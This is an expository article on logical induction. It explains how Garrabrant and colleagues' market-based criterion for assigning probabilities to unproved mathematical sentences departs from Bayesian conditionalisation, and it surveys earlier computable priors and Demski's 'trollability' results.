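# Logical induction: how it departs from Bayesian updating and which problems it leaves unsolved

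## Bayesian updating and the problem of unproved mathematical facts

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted, and revise them as it keeps thinking. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market and require that no efficient trading strategy can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The prices change from day to day, but not by Bayes' rule, the usual account of how a rational person learns from evidence. They departed from that rule to address an old problem with the standard theory of rational belief, which leaves no room for doubt about mathematics.

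### Degrees of belief and conditionalisation

Bayesians read a probability as a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a person is that a sentence is true. Betting gives the number a practical meaning. Someone who believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and she would buy or sell at that price.

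Conditionalisation is the usual rule for changing such beliefs. On learning that E is true, a person replaces each probability P(A) with P(A and E) divided by P(E). This removes the possibilities in which E is false and scales up the rest. Suppose the person's friend takes one of two coins from a bag without looking. One coin is fair and the other has heads on both sides, so the probability that he has the double-headed coin is 0.5. The probability that he has the double-headed coin and throws heads is also 0.5, and the probability that he has the fair coin and throws heads is 0.25, so the probability of heads is 0.75. If he throws heads, the probability that he has the double-headed coin rises to 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. A second head would raise it to four fifths. All of these numbers were already implicit in the person's beliefs before the first throw.

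The quotient P(A and E)/P(E) is the conditional probability of A given E. Bayesians argue that this is the confidence a person should have in A after learning E (Eells 1990, *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*). They disagree about whether conditioning is the only rational way to change one's mind. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber (1983) counts it as one of several acceptable ways, along with Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain observations. If P(E) is already 1, then P(A and E)/P(E) is just P(A), so learning E doesn't change the probability of A.

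### Coherence and the Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a man believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it will not. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he spends $1.20 to collect $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Garber calls degrees of belief coherent if no series of bets at the matching prices would lose in every possible state of the world. By a standard theorem, coherent degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

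*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) states the laws of probability for sentences in a formal language as three conditions. A trivially true sentence has probability 1, equivalent sentences have the same probability, and P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B). The other familiar rules follow from these, including the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1.

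The problem comes from the phrase "every possible state of the world", because a truth of logic or mathematics holds in all of them. Anyone who prices a ticket on such a truth at 90 cents will sell it for 90 cents and always have to pay out a dollar. Coherence, as ordinarily understood, therefore requires certainty about every logical consequence of what one accepts, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience.

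### Proof and computation

A formal theory consists of a precise language and a set of axioms. The example used here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a theorem is the last sentence of a proof. To refute a sentence is to prove its negation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes some sentences of its own language. Such sentences are called undecidable, and one of them expresses the claim that PA is consistent. Questions about a particular digit of pi are never undecidable, because a finite calculation answers them and PA proves the outcome of any calculation that ends.

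A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually prints the right value. A program can check whether a string of symbols is a valid proof in PA, so it can go through all finite strings and print every theorem. But no program can determine, for every sentence, whether that sentence will ever be printed.

A program that finishes "sooner or later" may take billions of years. Computer scientists therefore single out programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Trying every combination of true and false for n sentences takes 2ⁿ steps, so adding just one sentence doubles the work. Garrabrant and colleagues follow the usual practice of treating polynomial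 time as a rough stand-in for "efficient".

### The digit of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that someone who knows a computer's program may have about its output. If the input depends on a coin toss she hasn't seen, her uncertainty is empirical, and she has to look at the coin to resolve it. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and she hasn't done the calculation, her uncertainty is logical, and she can resolve it by thinking, without observing anything new. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that probability theory has tools only for empirical uncertainty.

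Their argument uses the sentence D, "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". Suppose D is true. Then D is a theorem, and a theorem follows from any sentence, including 1+1=2. If A implies B, the laws of probability require P(A) to be no greater than P(B), because B holds in every state of the world in which A does. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of D as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not 7, the same reasoning applies to the negation of D and forces P(D) to 0. A probability of one in ten, which almost anybody would give before calculating, is therefore incoherent whether or not D is true.

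To make a Dutch book against a reasoner, a bookmaker needs only to know some logical fact that the reasoner does not, an observation Garrabrant and colleagues credit to Eells. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, finds it perverse to judge such a reasoner incoherent. It is surely reasonable to prefer a bet that the trillionth digit of pi lies between 0 and 8 to a bet, at the same odds, that it is a 9. Yet if the digit is a 9, coherence requires everyone to prefer the second bet. Coherence would likewise have required a mathematician who was half confident in the axioms of set theory to be at least half confident in Fermat's Last Theorem, even decades before Andrew Wiles proved it.

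A coherent reasoner can still be uncertain about some mathematical sentences. Haim Gaifman, a logician, showed in the 1960s that a coherent assignment of probabilities which is certain of some axioms amounts to a probability distribution over the models of those axioms, the structures in which they all hold. An undecidable sentence is true in some models and false in others, so its probability can be between 0 and 1. Yuan gives the example of someone who accepts PA and then comes to believe that PA is consistent. She can condition on this in the normal way and discard the models in which it fails. Theorems, however, hold in every model. Shalizi (2021) concludes in *Bayesianism in Math* that no newly proved theorem can change a coherent reasoner's opinion of any conjecture, decidable or not, because all theorems have probability 1 from the start and conditioning on something with probability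 1 changes no beliefs.

Mathematicians do change their opinions in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes, which made many mathematicians more confident that infinitely many primes come in pairs two apart. Mathematicians also use numerical estimates. The prime number theorem suggests that a large number N has a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, before anyone has tried to divide it. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is roughly 1 in 230. A coherent reasoner cannot make any of these judgements.

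### Weakening coherence

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, complained of this difficulty in 1967. A person with money at stake on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked for an extension of the theory that would allow for the cost of thinking, and he suspected but could not prove that any such allowance would lead to paradox. His complaint implies that the requirement to compute regardless of cost should be dropped, but it does not settle what someone who has stopped calculating should believe.

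Ian Hacking's answer of the same year, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, ties the constraints to what a person knows. Under realistic personalism, the weakest of the positions he distinguishes, she may give a positive probability to any statement that she does not know to be false. Hacking uses "know" so strictly that she can know p, know that p implies q and know the rule for drawing the inference, yet still not know q because she has never put them together. P(A) ≤ P(B) therefore must hold only once she knows that A implies B. Corfield adds that she is not shown to be irrational just because another person could win money from her, since somebody who knew more about physics or the date of the next general election could do the same. Hacking has a separate reason for doing easy sums before betting, which is that free information can only raise the expected value of one's choices.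 Corfield points out that this principle also applies to a man who is about to bet on the colour of his own socks and could simply look down, a case that logical omniscience does not cover.

Hacking gives up any rule for the time before the proof arrives. A person who has not settled whether A implies B may assign almost any pair of probabilities to them, and Garrabrant and colleagues object that this is the period when guidance was wanted. Deciding how much logic to enforce is also hard. Corfield imagines someone who believes to degree 0.6 that 91 is prime. She must give 7 × 13 = 91 a probability of at most 0.4 only if she has noticed that the two claims conflict.

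Gaifman returned to the question in 2004 in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. He proposed applying the laws of probability only to a limited set of sentences and the implications among them that a reasoner can establish with its available resources. This is more systematic than Hacking's appeal to knowledge because it specifies where the usual mathematics still applies. Even there, the laws permit many different probability assignments. When the reasoner finds a longer proof, an assignment that previously satisfied the laws may violate one of them, and there are several possible ways to repair it.

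### Good's changing probabilities

The statistician I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950, and he made repairing incoherent beliefs central to his account. He held that a probability can change through thought alone, without new evidence, and he called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". Garber knew of no place where Good worked the idea out systematically, and reconstructs it as follows. When someone learns that a hypothesis h entails a piece of evidence e, she sets the probability of e given h to 1, then adjusts her other beliefs until they are as coherent as her knowledge of logic allows. She aims for coherence by the end of inquiry and need not have it at every moment before then.

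Garber first objects that "adjusts" allows too many different changes. Suppose an agent has P(h) = 0.5 and P(h and e) = 0.3. Once she knows that h entails e, the two numbers must be equal. She can lower P(h) to 0.3, raise P(h and e) to 0.5, or raise both to 0.6. The discovery may therefore count against h, leave its probability unchanged or support it, and the proposal doesn't determine which. The objection is sound, and it also applies to Hacking and Gaifman, whose accounts likewise identify when beliefs are incoherent without specifying how to revise them.

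Garber thinks an even more serious problem is that Good's scheme fails on a puzzle Clark Glymour raised in 1980. In 1915, Einstein used an anomaly in Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, so it already had probability 1, and conditioning on it could not raise the probability of anything. Garber attributes Einstein's added confidence to a logical discovery, that the new theory entailed the anomaly. But when e is already certain, the probability of e given h is already 1, so the discovery gives Good's reasoner nothing to adjust.

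### Deduction as evidence

Garber's own proposal keeps both coherence and conditionalisation but shrinks the language. A scientist who works on one problem needs only a few sentences: some hypotheses, some possible evidence, and claims such as "h entails e". Garber treats each sentence as an unanalysed whole. The possible states of the world are then all the ways of assigning true or false to these sentences, and "h entails e" is false in some of them even if it is a theorem of logic. A bet against it no longer loses in every state, so coherence permits a probability below 1. To give "entails" some of its meaning, Garber requires e to be true in every state where h and "h entails e" are both true. He proves that this condition still allows doubt about nearly all entailments.

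The scientist can now learn a piece of logic in the way she learns that a coin has landed heads. In Garber's numerical example e is old evidence with probability 1, and the remaining probability is spread like this:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The hypothesis h starts with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The scientist then discovers that h entails e, keeps only the left-hand column, and divides its entries by their total. This raises the probability of h to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

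The drawback is that Garber's reasoner may know very little of the logic she is reasoning about. She must still know all the tautologies of her small language, but she need not notice that if h entails e and e entails f, then h entails f. Garber could add this and similar requirements, but he concedes that each one would bring her closer to logical omniscience again.

The larger gap is that Garber's conditions do not determine whether the discovery supports h. Besides the table above, they allow one with 0.16 and 0.24 in the top row and 0.24 and 0.36 in the bottom row. The probabilities of h and of the entailment both still start at 0.4, but the discovery leaves the probability of h unchanged. The conditions also allow 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, in which case the discovery lowers the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.25. The discovery supports h only if the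 scientist already thought the entailment more likely if h is true than if h is false, and Garber reports that he could not find an illuminating description of the cases in which she should think so.

Corfield works through a similar case in a comment on Yuan's article. A student has derived a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that at height zero the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring, which the student already knew. Corfield supposes a probability of 0.1 that the formula is wrong but still passes this test. The total probability of passing is then 0.6, and the student's confidence in the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. If the student had chosen 0.4 instead of 0.1, it would have risen only to about 56%. Shalizi thinks that having to make up such a number, the probability of a known result if the conjecture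 is false, cripples the whole approach.

For one formula and one test, an experienced mathematician can perhaps estimate the probability from experience of how often wrong formulas pass. A reasoner meant to deal with arithmetic in general has a much harder task. It would treat each theorem printed by a theorem-proving program as an observation, and before conditioning on that observation it would need a joint probability for it and every conjecture it might bear on. This amounts to a prior over what deduction will reveal. The prior has to give weight to some outputs that are in fact impossible, because a prior that excluded all of them would already be logically omniscient. It also has to be computable, but no computable, coherent prior assigns probability 1 to the axioms of PA.

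## Computable priors over arithmetic before 2016, and how true theorems can mislead them

The natural Bayesian plan for mathematics is to choose a prior, which assigns probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic before any are proved, and then condition on each theorem once it is proved. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013), a note on a MIRI workshop held that December, describes this plan. Hahn imagines a mathematician who keeps a finite set of sentences in mind, applies the laws of probability only within that set, much as Gaifman proposed in 2004, and updates by Bayes' rule whenever she accepts a new axiom. Many priors fit this description, and the workshop's participants tried to find the best one.

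MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), divides the search for a prior into two problems, defining the possibilities and deciding how much weight each deserves. A fully coherent reasoner spreads her probability over complete and consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence as true or false. A reasoner with limited time can't tell which theories are consistent, so Soares and Fallenstein suggest that she keep any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discard it once she finds a contradiction. In 2014 they knew of no fully satisfactory way to weight the possibilities.

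### Demski's random theories

Of the existing proposals, Hahn judged Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) the closest to satisfactory. Demski published it two years before the agenda appeared, while he was at the Institute for Creative Technologies in California. He starts with a device that writes random sentences one symbol at a time, so that short sentences come up more often than long ones. He builds a theory by drawing sentences from the device endlessly and keeping each one unless it contradicts those already kept. The prior probability of a sentence A is the chance that A is among the sentences kept.

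These probabilities obey all the usual laws. A provable sentence can never contradict a consistent list, so once the device produces it, as it eventually will, it will join the list. It therefore has probability 1. If A implies B, then once A is on the list, nothing that contradicts B can join, so B will eventually join too. B is therefore at least as probable as A. For any A, exactly one of A and its negation ends up on the list, so their probabilities sum to 1. To apply the method to arithmetic, one can put the axioms of PA on the list before the drawing starts. Every theorem of PA then has probability 1, and undecidable sentences can have probabilities between 0 and 1.

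No computer can carry out this procedure, because each draw requires knowing whether the new list is consistent. A program can search for a contradiction and will find one in finite time if one exists, but a search that has found nothing so far doesn't show that the list is consistent. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop, could settle the question by determining whether the search stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

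Demski's remedy is to approximate the prior with a program that builds the list repeatedly. On run t, it spends time t looking for contradictions after each draw and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. Each run ends when A or its negation appears, and the program keeps count. As t grows, the checks catch more of the inconsistent lists, and the share of runs that end in A approaches the prior probability of A. Until the checks are long enough to find a proof of A, the program treats A exactly as it would an unprovable sentence, and its estimate depends on how well A fits with the other sentences it has accepted. This is a reasonable way to treat a conjecture. But the estimates change because the program throws out inconsistent lists, not because it conditions on a theorem, and nobody can tell from an estimate how far it still has to move.

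The prior also handles statistical evidence badly, as Paul Christiano pointed out. Hahn's example uses a property F that the axioms don't settle, so that F(1), F(2) and so on each have probability 1/2. Suppose the mathematician learns that exactly 90% of the first 10¹⁰⁰ cases are true. She should presumably give each of them a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process instead decides cases as if by tossing a fair coin until it has made 10⁹⁹ of them false, after about 2 × 10⁹⁹ cases, and must then make the rest true. Short sentences tend to come up early, before the false cases run out, so F(7) keeps a probability near 1/2, as does F(c) for any enormous number c with a short description.

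Demski himself points out another drawback, which is that the probability of a general claim about numbers need not approach 1 as more and more of its instances are confirmed. This can happen because he uses first-order logic, in which a structure can satisfy every numbered instance and still contain extra elements for which the claim fails. A condition that Gaifman introduced in 1964 would rule this out by setting the probability that every number has a property F equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all numbers up to n have F. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a prior that satisfies this condition in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate that prior even in the limit. In a July 2013 mailing-list thread, *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, Demski stated the general result that no prior that a program can approximate satisfies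 the unrestricted condition.

### Why no computable prior is coherent with PA

Demski's prior is coherent but not computable. No prior can be both for a reasoner who accepts PA, because no program can separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Such a program would have to halt on every sentence, answering "yes" if PA proves it, "no" if PA refutes it, and either answer if the sentence is undecidable.

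Suppose a program S did this. We could then write a second program R that uses its own text, which is a standard trick. R forms the sentence "R prints 0" and runs S on it, then prints 1 if S answers "yes" and 0 if S answers "no". Either way R stops after a finite calculation, and PA proves the outcome of any such calculation. If S answers "yes", PA proves that R prints 1 and so refutes the sentence, which means S should have answered "no". If S answers "no", PA proves the sentence, and S should have answered "yes". S is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Logicians call the two sets of sentences recursively inseparable.

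Suppose that a computable prior P is coherent with PA, so it gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. A program could compute P(A) to within a quarter and answer "yes" if the result is above one half and "no" otherwise. This would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. The proof uses only these two values, so no computable prior can assign them correctly, even if it breaks every other law of probability.

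### How far from computable a coherent prior must be

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, adopt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demand that a theory of inductive reasoning should use probabilities that someone can actually access and a language rich enough for science. Their weakest standard of access is arithmetical definability, which a prior meets if some formula in the language of arithmetic fixes its values to any desired accuracy. All computable priors are definable in this sense, and so are many that no program can compute.

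Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed the leading framework in 1982. It adds a few empirical predicates to the language of arithmetic and keeps the numbers the same in every possible state of the world. Every truth of arithmetic therefore has probability 1, including those that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. If a formula of arithmetic could define such a prior, "has probability 1" would define truth for sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that, so no Gaifman-Snir prior is arithmetically definable.

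Gaifman and Snir knew of this result and proposed to call a prior definable if a formula fixes its values on simple empirical statements, which determine all its other values. Mercier and colleagues reply that this definition leaves out the arithmetic that made the language rich. They trace the problem to Gaifman's condition, which holds whenever every possible state contains the same numbers. Keeping the condition without that assumption doesn't help, because a prior that accepts PA and satisfies Gaifman's condition must give every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

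They therefore use a weaker framework, in which a prior must give probability 1 to whatever PA proves, and the probability that at least one of two sentences holds must be the sum of their probabilities if PA proves them incompatible. To construct an example, they go through all sentences in order and add each one to PA, unless the theory built so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. The result is a complete theory, and a prior that gives probability 1 to every sentence in it meets the requirements. Conditioning could never change such a prior because all its values are 0 or 1. They fix this by building several theories from different empirical starting assumptions and averaging the resulting priors.

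Priors of this kind are what logicians call Δ₂. A program can print guesses for each probability that eventually converge to the right value, but it never guarantees how close a guess is. Demski's prior, started from the axioms of PA, is also Δ₂. Mercier and colleagues prove that Δ₂ is the best possible. No program can even supply ever better lower bounds, such as "the probability is no less than 0.4", for every sentence. A lower bound for the negation of A gives an upper bound for A, since the two probabilities sum to 1, so such a program would compute the prior, which the separation argument rules out. Mercier and colleagues don't accept the defence that statistics also relies on methods that work only in the limit, because those methods usually come with known rates of convergence and these priors do not.

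### Halving the odds with true theorems

A computable prior cannot know all the theorems of PA in advance, so the remaining option is to let it learn them. Such a prior need only respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check with truth tables. Proofs then give it new information, as they do for Garber's scientist. Demski favoured this approach because a reasoner who conditions on a proof responds in the way her earlier self would have endorsed. He had already built one such prior, but he didn't know whether its probabilities would converge as more theorems came in.

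*All Mathematicians are Trollable*, which Demski published no later than May 2016, proves that a "troll" can manipulate a reasoner's beliefs by choosing which theorems to tell her, even if all of them are true. Demski credited a simpler version of the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant's version applies to any computable prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem of PA probability 0. The last condition ensures that the reasoner can condition on any theorem she is shown.

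Let A be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The proof first shows that some theorem T has P(T given A) of at most 1/2. Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given A. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given A. Comparing probabilities given A with 1/2 would then separate theorems from refutable sentences, and no program can do that. (If a program can only approximate the prior's values, it may be unable to tell whether a value is exactly 1/2. The argument still works with a cut-off of 0.6, and joining two theorems found in this way with "and" gives a single theorem with a probability of at most 0.36 given A.)

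The troll now shows the reasoner a proof of "A implies T", which is a theorem because anything implies a theorem. Conditioning on it removes at least half of the cases in which A is true, namely those in which T is false, and none of the cases in which A is false. The odds of A, P(A) divided by P(not A), therefore fall by at least half.

Take a reasoner who gives A and T probability 1/2 each and regards them as independent:

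| | T is true | T is false |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A is false | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Learning "A implies T" removes the upper right-hand entry. A keeps 1/4 out of the remaining 3/4, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2. The new probabilities still meet the theorem's conditions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the step. If each step exactly halves the odds, the probability of A falls from 1/3 to 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and then 1/33 after the fifth step, when the odds are 1:32.

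It is often reasonable to lose confidence in a claim on learning that it has a surprising consequence. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. It implies the Banach-Tarski paradox, which says that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that reassemble into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this for the first time may well trust the axiom less. In the troll's case, however, T is a theorem, so it follows from "not A" as well as from A, but the reasoner has been shown only that it follows from A. If the troll in the example went on to prove T itself, the lower right-hand entry would vanish too, and the probability of A would return to 1/2.

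The troll raises the probability of A by applying the same method to "not A". It finds a theorem T whose probability given "not A" is at most 1/2 and proves "not A implies T". This removes at least half of the cases in which A is false and none of those in which A is true, so the odds of A at least double. Starting from odds of 1 to 32, five exact doublings bring the probability of A back to 1/2, and five more raise it to 32/33, or about 97%.

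Demski's original theorem concerns a reasoner who learns "PA proves T" instead of T. He required her beliefs to obey GLS, a logic of provability whose rules a program can check and which assumes that everything PA proves is true. The troll now targets the sentence "PA does not refute A". By the separation argument, there is a theorem T such that "PA does not refute T" has a probability of at most 1/2 given this sentence. The troll shows her that PA proves "A implies T". If PA refutes A, it proves that A implies anything, so this news rules out none of the cases in which PA refutes A. If PA does not refute A but proves that A implies T, it cannot refute T, so the news removes at least half the probability of the cases in which PA does not refute A. This at least halves the odds of "PA does not refute A". The probability of A falls too, because A can be no more probable than that sentence.

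### Why the probabilities need not converge

A troll can work on many sentences in stages. At stage n, it takes the first n sentences that the prior still leaves uncertain and pushes the probability of each below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n, skipping any that become settled on the way. Some sentences stay uncertain forever, and their probabilities keep swinging between values close to 0 and values close to 1. If every sentence eventually reached a probability of exactly 0 or 1, then, at least for a prior whose values a program can compute exactly, a program could run this procedure until any given sentence was settled. No theorem can reach 0 and no refutable sentence can reach 1, so the program would separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

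The troll can also manipulate a reasoner's beliefs about sentences that PA will eventually prove or refute, as long as the reasoner has not seen the proof. She can be almost certain that a conjecture is false until she sees its proof. This is more damaging than having manipulated beliefs about sentences that PA can never settle, which one might not care much about.

### The reasoner's own order of proofs

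Demski's main concern was whether reasoners of this kind are "trolling themselves". Few mathematicians have to fear a troll, meaning an opponent who feeds them true theorems in a misleading order. But a reasoner who searches for proofs finds theorems in some order, and an unlucky order would affect her beliefs exactly as a troll would. She would need principles for choosing what to prove next, and the theories of logical uncertainty known at the time put few constraints on the order of theorems.

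A comment at MIRI suggested a defence, which Demski illustrates with a pit of coloured balls. Someone who sees ten red balls will draw different conclusions about the pit depending on whether a friend picked them at random or looked for red ones. Similarly, a reasoner who expects to see only evidence against A has little reason to change her mind when she sees it. Demski did not yet know how to model the selection of proofs. He also hoped for a prior that could withstand any troll with less computing power than itself.

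His follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (20 May 2016), removes much of that hope. It describes a troll that needs no skill. The troll goes through the theorems of PA in turn, T₁, T₂, …, and proves "A implies T₁", "A implies T₂" and so on. Demski argues in terms of provability, but the reasoning is easier to follow in Garrabrant's setting. After n steps the odds of A are P(A and T₁ and … and Tₙ) divided by P(not A). The numerator never increases with n. If it converged to some positive number L, then after finitely many steps it would be so close to L that every other theorem would have a probability above 0.9, given A and the theorems used so far. Every refutable sentence would then have a probability below 0.1, and the prior would separate the two kinds of sentence, which no computable prior can do. The numerator must therefore shrink to zero, and so must the probability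 of A.

The reasoner cannot become confident of the coming theorems fast enough to stop the troll from manipulating her probability for A, even if the list is perfectly regular and she has far more computing power than the troll and an excellent method for predicting sequences. She is safe only if she proves the theorems before the troll shows them to her, since conditioning on something she already knows has no effect. Even this fails if she chooses what to prove by guessing what the troll will do next, and the order in which her own search finds theorems can still mislead her.

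The results leave open whether an ordinary theorem prover, not designed to target A, would produce such an order. Demski found his theorem concerning but "not yet totally damning", and still hoped for convergence over some broad class of orders. He also saw a conflict between two things he wanted. A reasoner who revises her mathematical beliefs by any method other than conditioning would, judging by her current beliefs, prefer to rewrite herself to use conditioning, but conditioning exposes her to the troll. By June, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he thought the theorem cast doubt on the assumptions behind his approach.

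The idea of modelling how the proofs were selected held up better. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that Sam Eisenstat later built from a version of this idea, and the theorem does not apply to it, though work published in 2020 on filtered evidence found further difficulties. In September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues took a different approach with their market, which does not condition on theorems.

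## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of 12 September 2016, the institute's researchers wanted a reasoner to learn both relationships among provable claims, such as that a program cannot output both 3 and 4, and statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of pi. They had simple algorithms for each goal, but the two kinds of algorithm seemed incompatible. Garrabrant's attempts to achieve both goals at once led to the market and to logical induction.

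The logical induction criterion is a condition on a sequence of price lists. Any sequence that meets it is a logical inductor, and the theory includes an algorithm that produces one such sequence.

### The growing list of theorems

A logical inductor works alongside a theorem prover. Garrabrant and colleagues define a deductive process as a program that outputs a finite list of sentences Dₙ for each day n, where each list includes all the earlier ones. In their standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. They compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database, with the reasoner unable to influence what they prove next.

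On any given day, the list leaves most sentences undecided. A world assigns true or false to every sentence of the language. It is propositionally consistent if it respects "and", "or" and "not", so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. It need not respect anything else about arithmetic. For example, a slow program cannot output both 0 and 1 on input 7, but some propositionally consistent worlds make both "it outputs 0 on input 7" and "it outputs 1 on input 7" true. These worlds remain possible until the deductive process prints theorems that exclude them.

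The worlds still possible on day n are the propositionally consistent ones in which every sentence on Dₙ is true. Garrabrant and his co-authors chose this weak standard because a program can apply it. A program can use truth tables to check whether an assignment of truth values to finitely many sentences fits a finite list of theorems, but no program can test in general whether an assignment is consistent with PA. As the list grows, it rules out more worlds. With the standard deductive process, only the worlds consistent with PA remain possible on every day.

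The algorithm therefore starts with very little information. Its theorem prover in effect supplies statements such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", but not what the numbered sentences mean.

### Prices

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. The list Pₙ gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1. A share of a sentence A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at the listed price whenever anyone asks.

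The definition doesn't require prices to obey the laws of probability. A market can price both A and its negation at 90 cents. Such prices are a mistake only because a trader could make money from them, and the rest of the theory specifies which traders are allowed.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in one column of a spreadsheet with probabilities each day. Writing the probabilities down separates what the reasoner already believes from what she could work out with more time. For example, most people know immediately that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count if the row of ones is long. In the algorithm described below, each day's column covers only finitely many sentences, and all others have probability 0.

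### Traders and why their orders must be continuous

A trader is a rule that places an order every day. Given the day number n, it produces a formula for how many shares of certain sentences to buy, where a negative number means a sale. The formula can use prices from any day up to and including day n. It combines them with rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by quantities that are always at least 1. The trader can borrow freely, and its cash balance records what it has paid and received.

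One such trader compares A with "not not A", which has the same truth value. It subtracts the price of A from the price of "not not A", in dollars, then buys that many shares of A and sells that many shares of "not not A". If A costs 50 cents and "not not A" costs 60 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of A for 5 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for 6 cents. It keeps 1 cent, and the two holdings cancel in every propositionally consistent world. If "not not A" is cheaper, the trader sells A and buys "not not A" instead, and again makes a profit. The rule requires no information about what A means.

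The size of an order must vary continuously with the prices, so a small enough change in a price can cause only a small change in the order. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate why with the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Suppose a trader bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one share otherwise. At 49 cents it would buy a share worth $1, and at 50 cents it would sell a share worth nothing. It would make at least 50 cents at any price.

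If a trader's order changes continuously with the price, and it buys at some prices and sells at others, it must place no order at some price in between. For example, it could buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, sell one share at any price from 51 cents up, and change its order steadily in between. It would place no order at 50 cents, so the market has a price at which this trader cannot profit. Requiring continuity amounts to letting traders read prices only to finite precision.

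### Exploitation

In any world W that is still possible on day n, a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and $0 if it is false. A trader's net worth in W on day n is the sum of Tᵢ(A) × (W(A) − Pᵢ(A)) over all days i up to n and all sentences A it traded, where W(A) is the value of a share of A in W, Pᵢ(A) is its price on day i, and Tᵢ(A) is the number of shares of A the trader bought that day.

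The trader exploits the market if these net worths, taken over every day n and every world still possible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. This means the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no limit. A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a market charges 50 cents for "1+1=2" every day, and a trader buys one share daily. If the theorem first appears on the list on day 11, then after day 10 some possible worlds still make the sentence false, and in those worlds the trader is down $5. From day 11 on, no such world remains, so every share, including the first ten, gains 50 cents. After 1,000 days the trader is up $500 in every possible world. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −$5 and has no upper limit.

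A trader can exploit the market even when none of the sentences it trades is provable. In another example from Garrabrant and colleagues, PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten shares of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one set of shares is worth $10 in every remaining world, so the trader has gained at least $5. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase every day.

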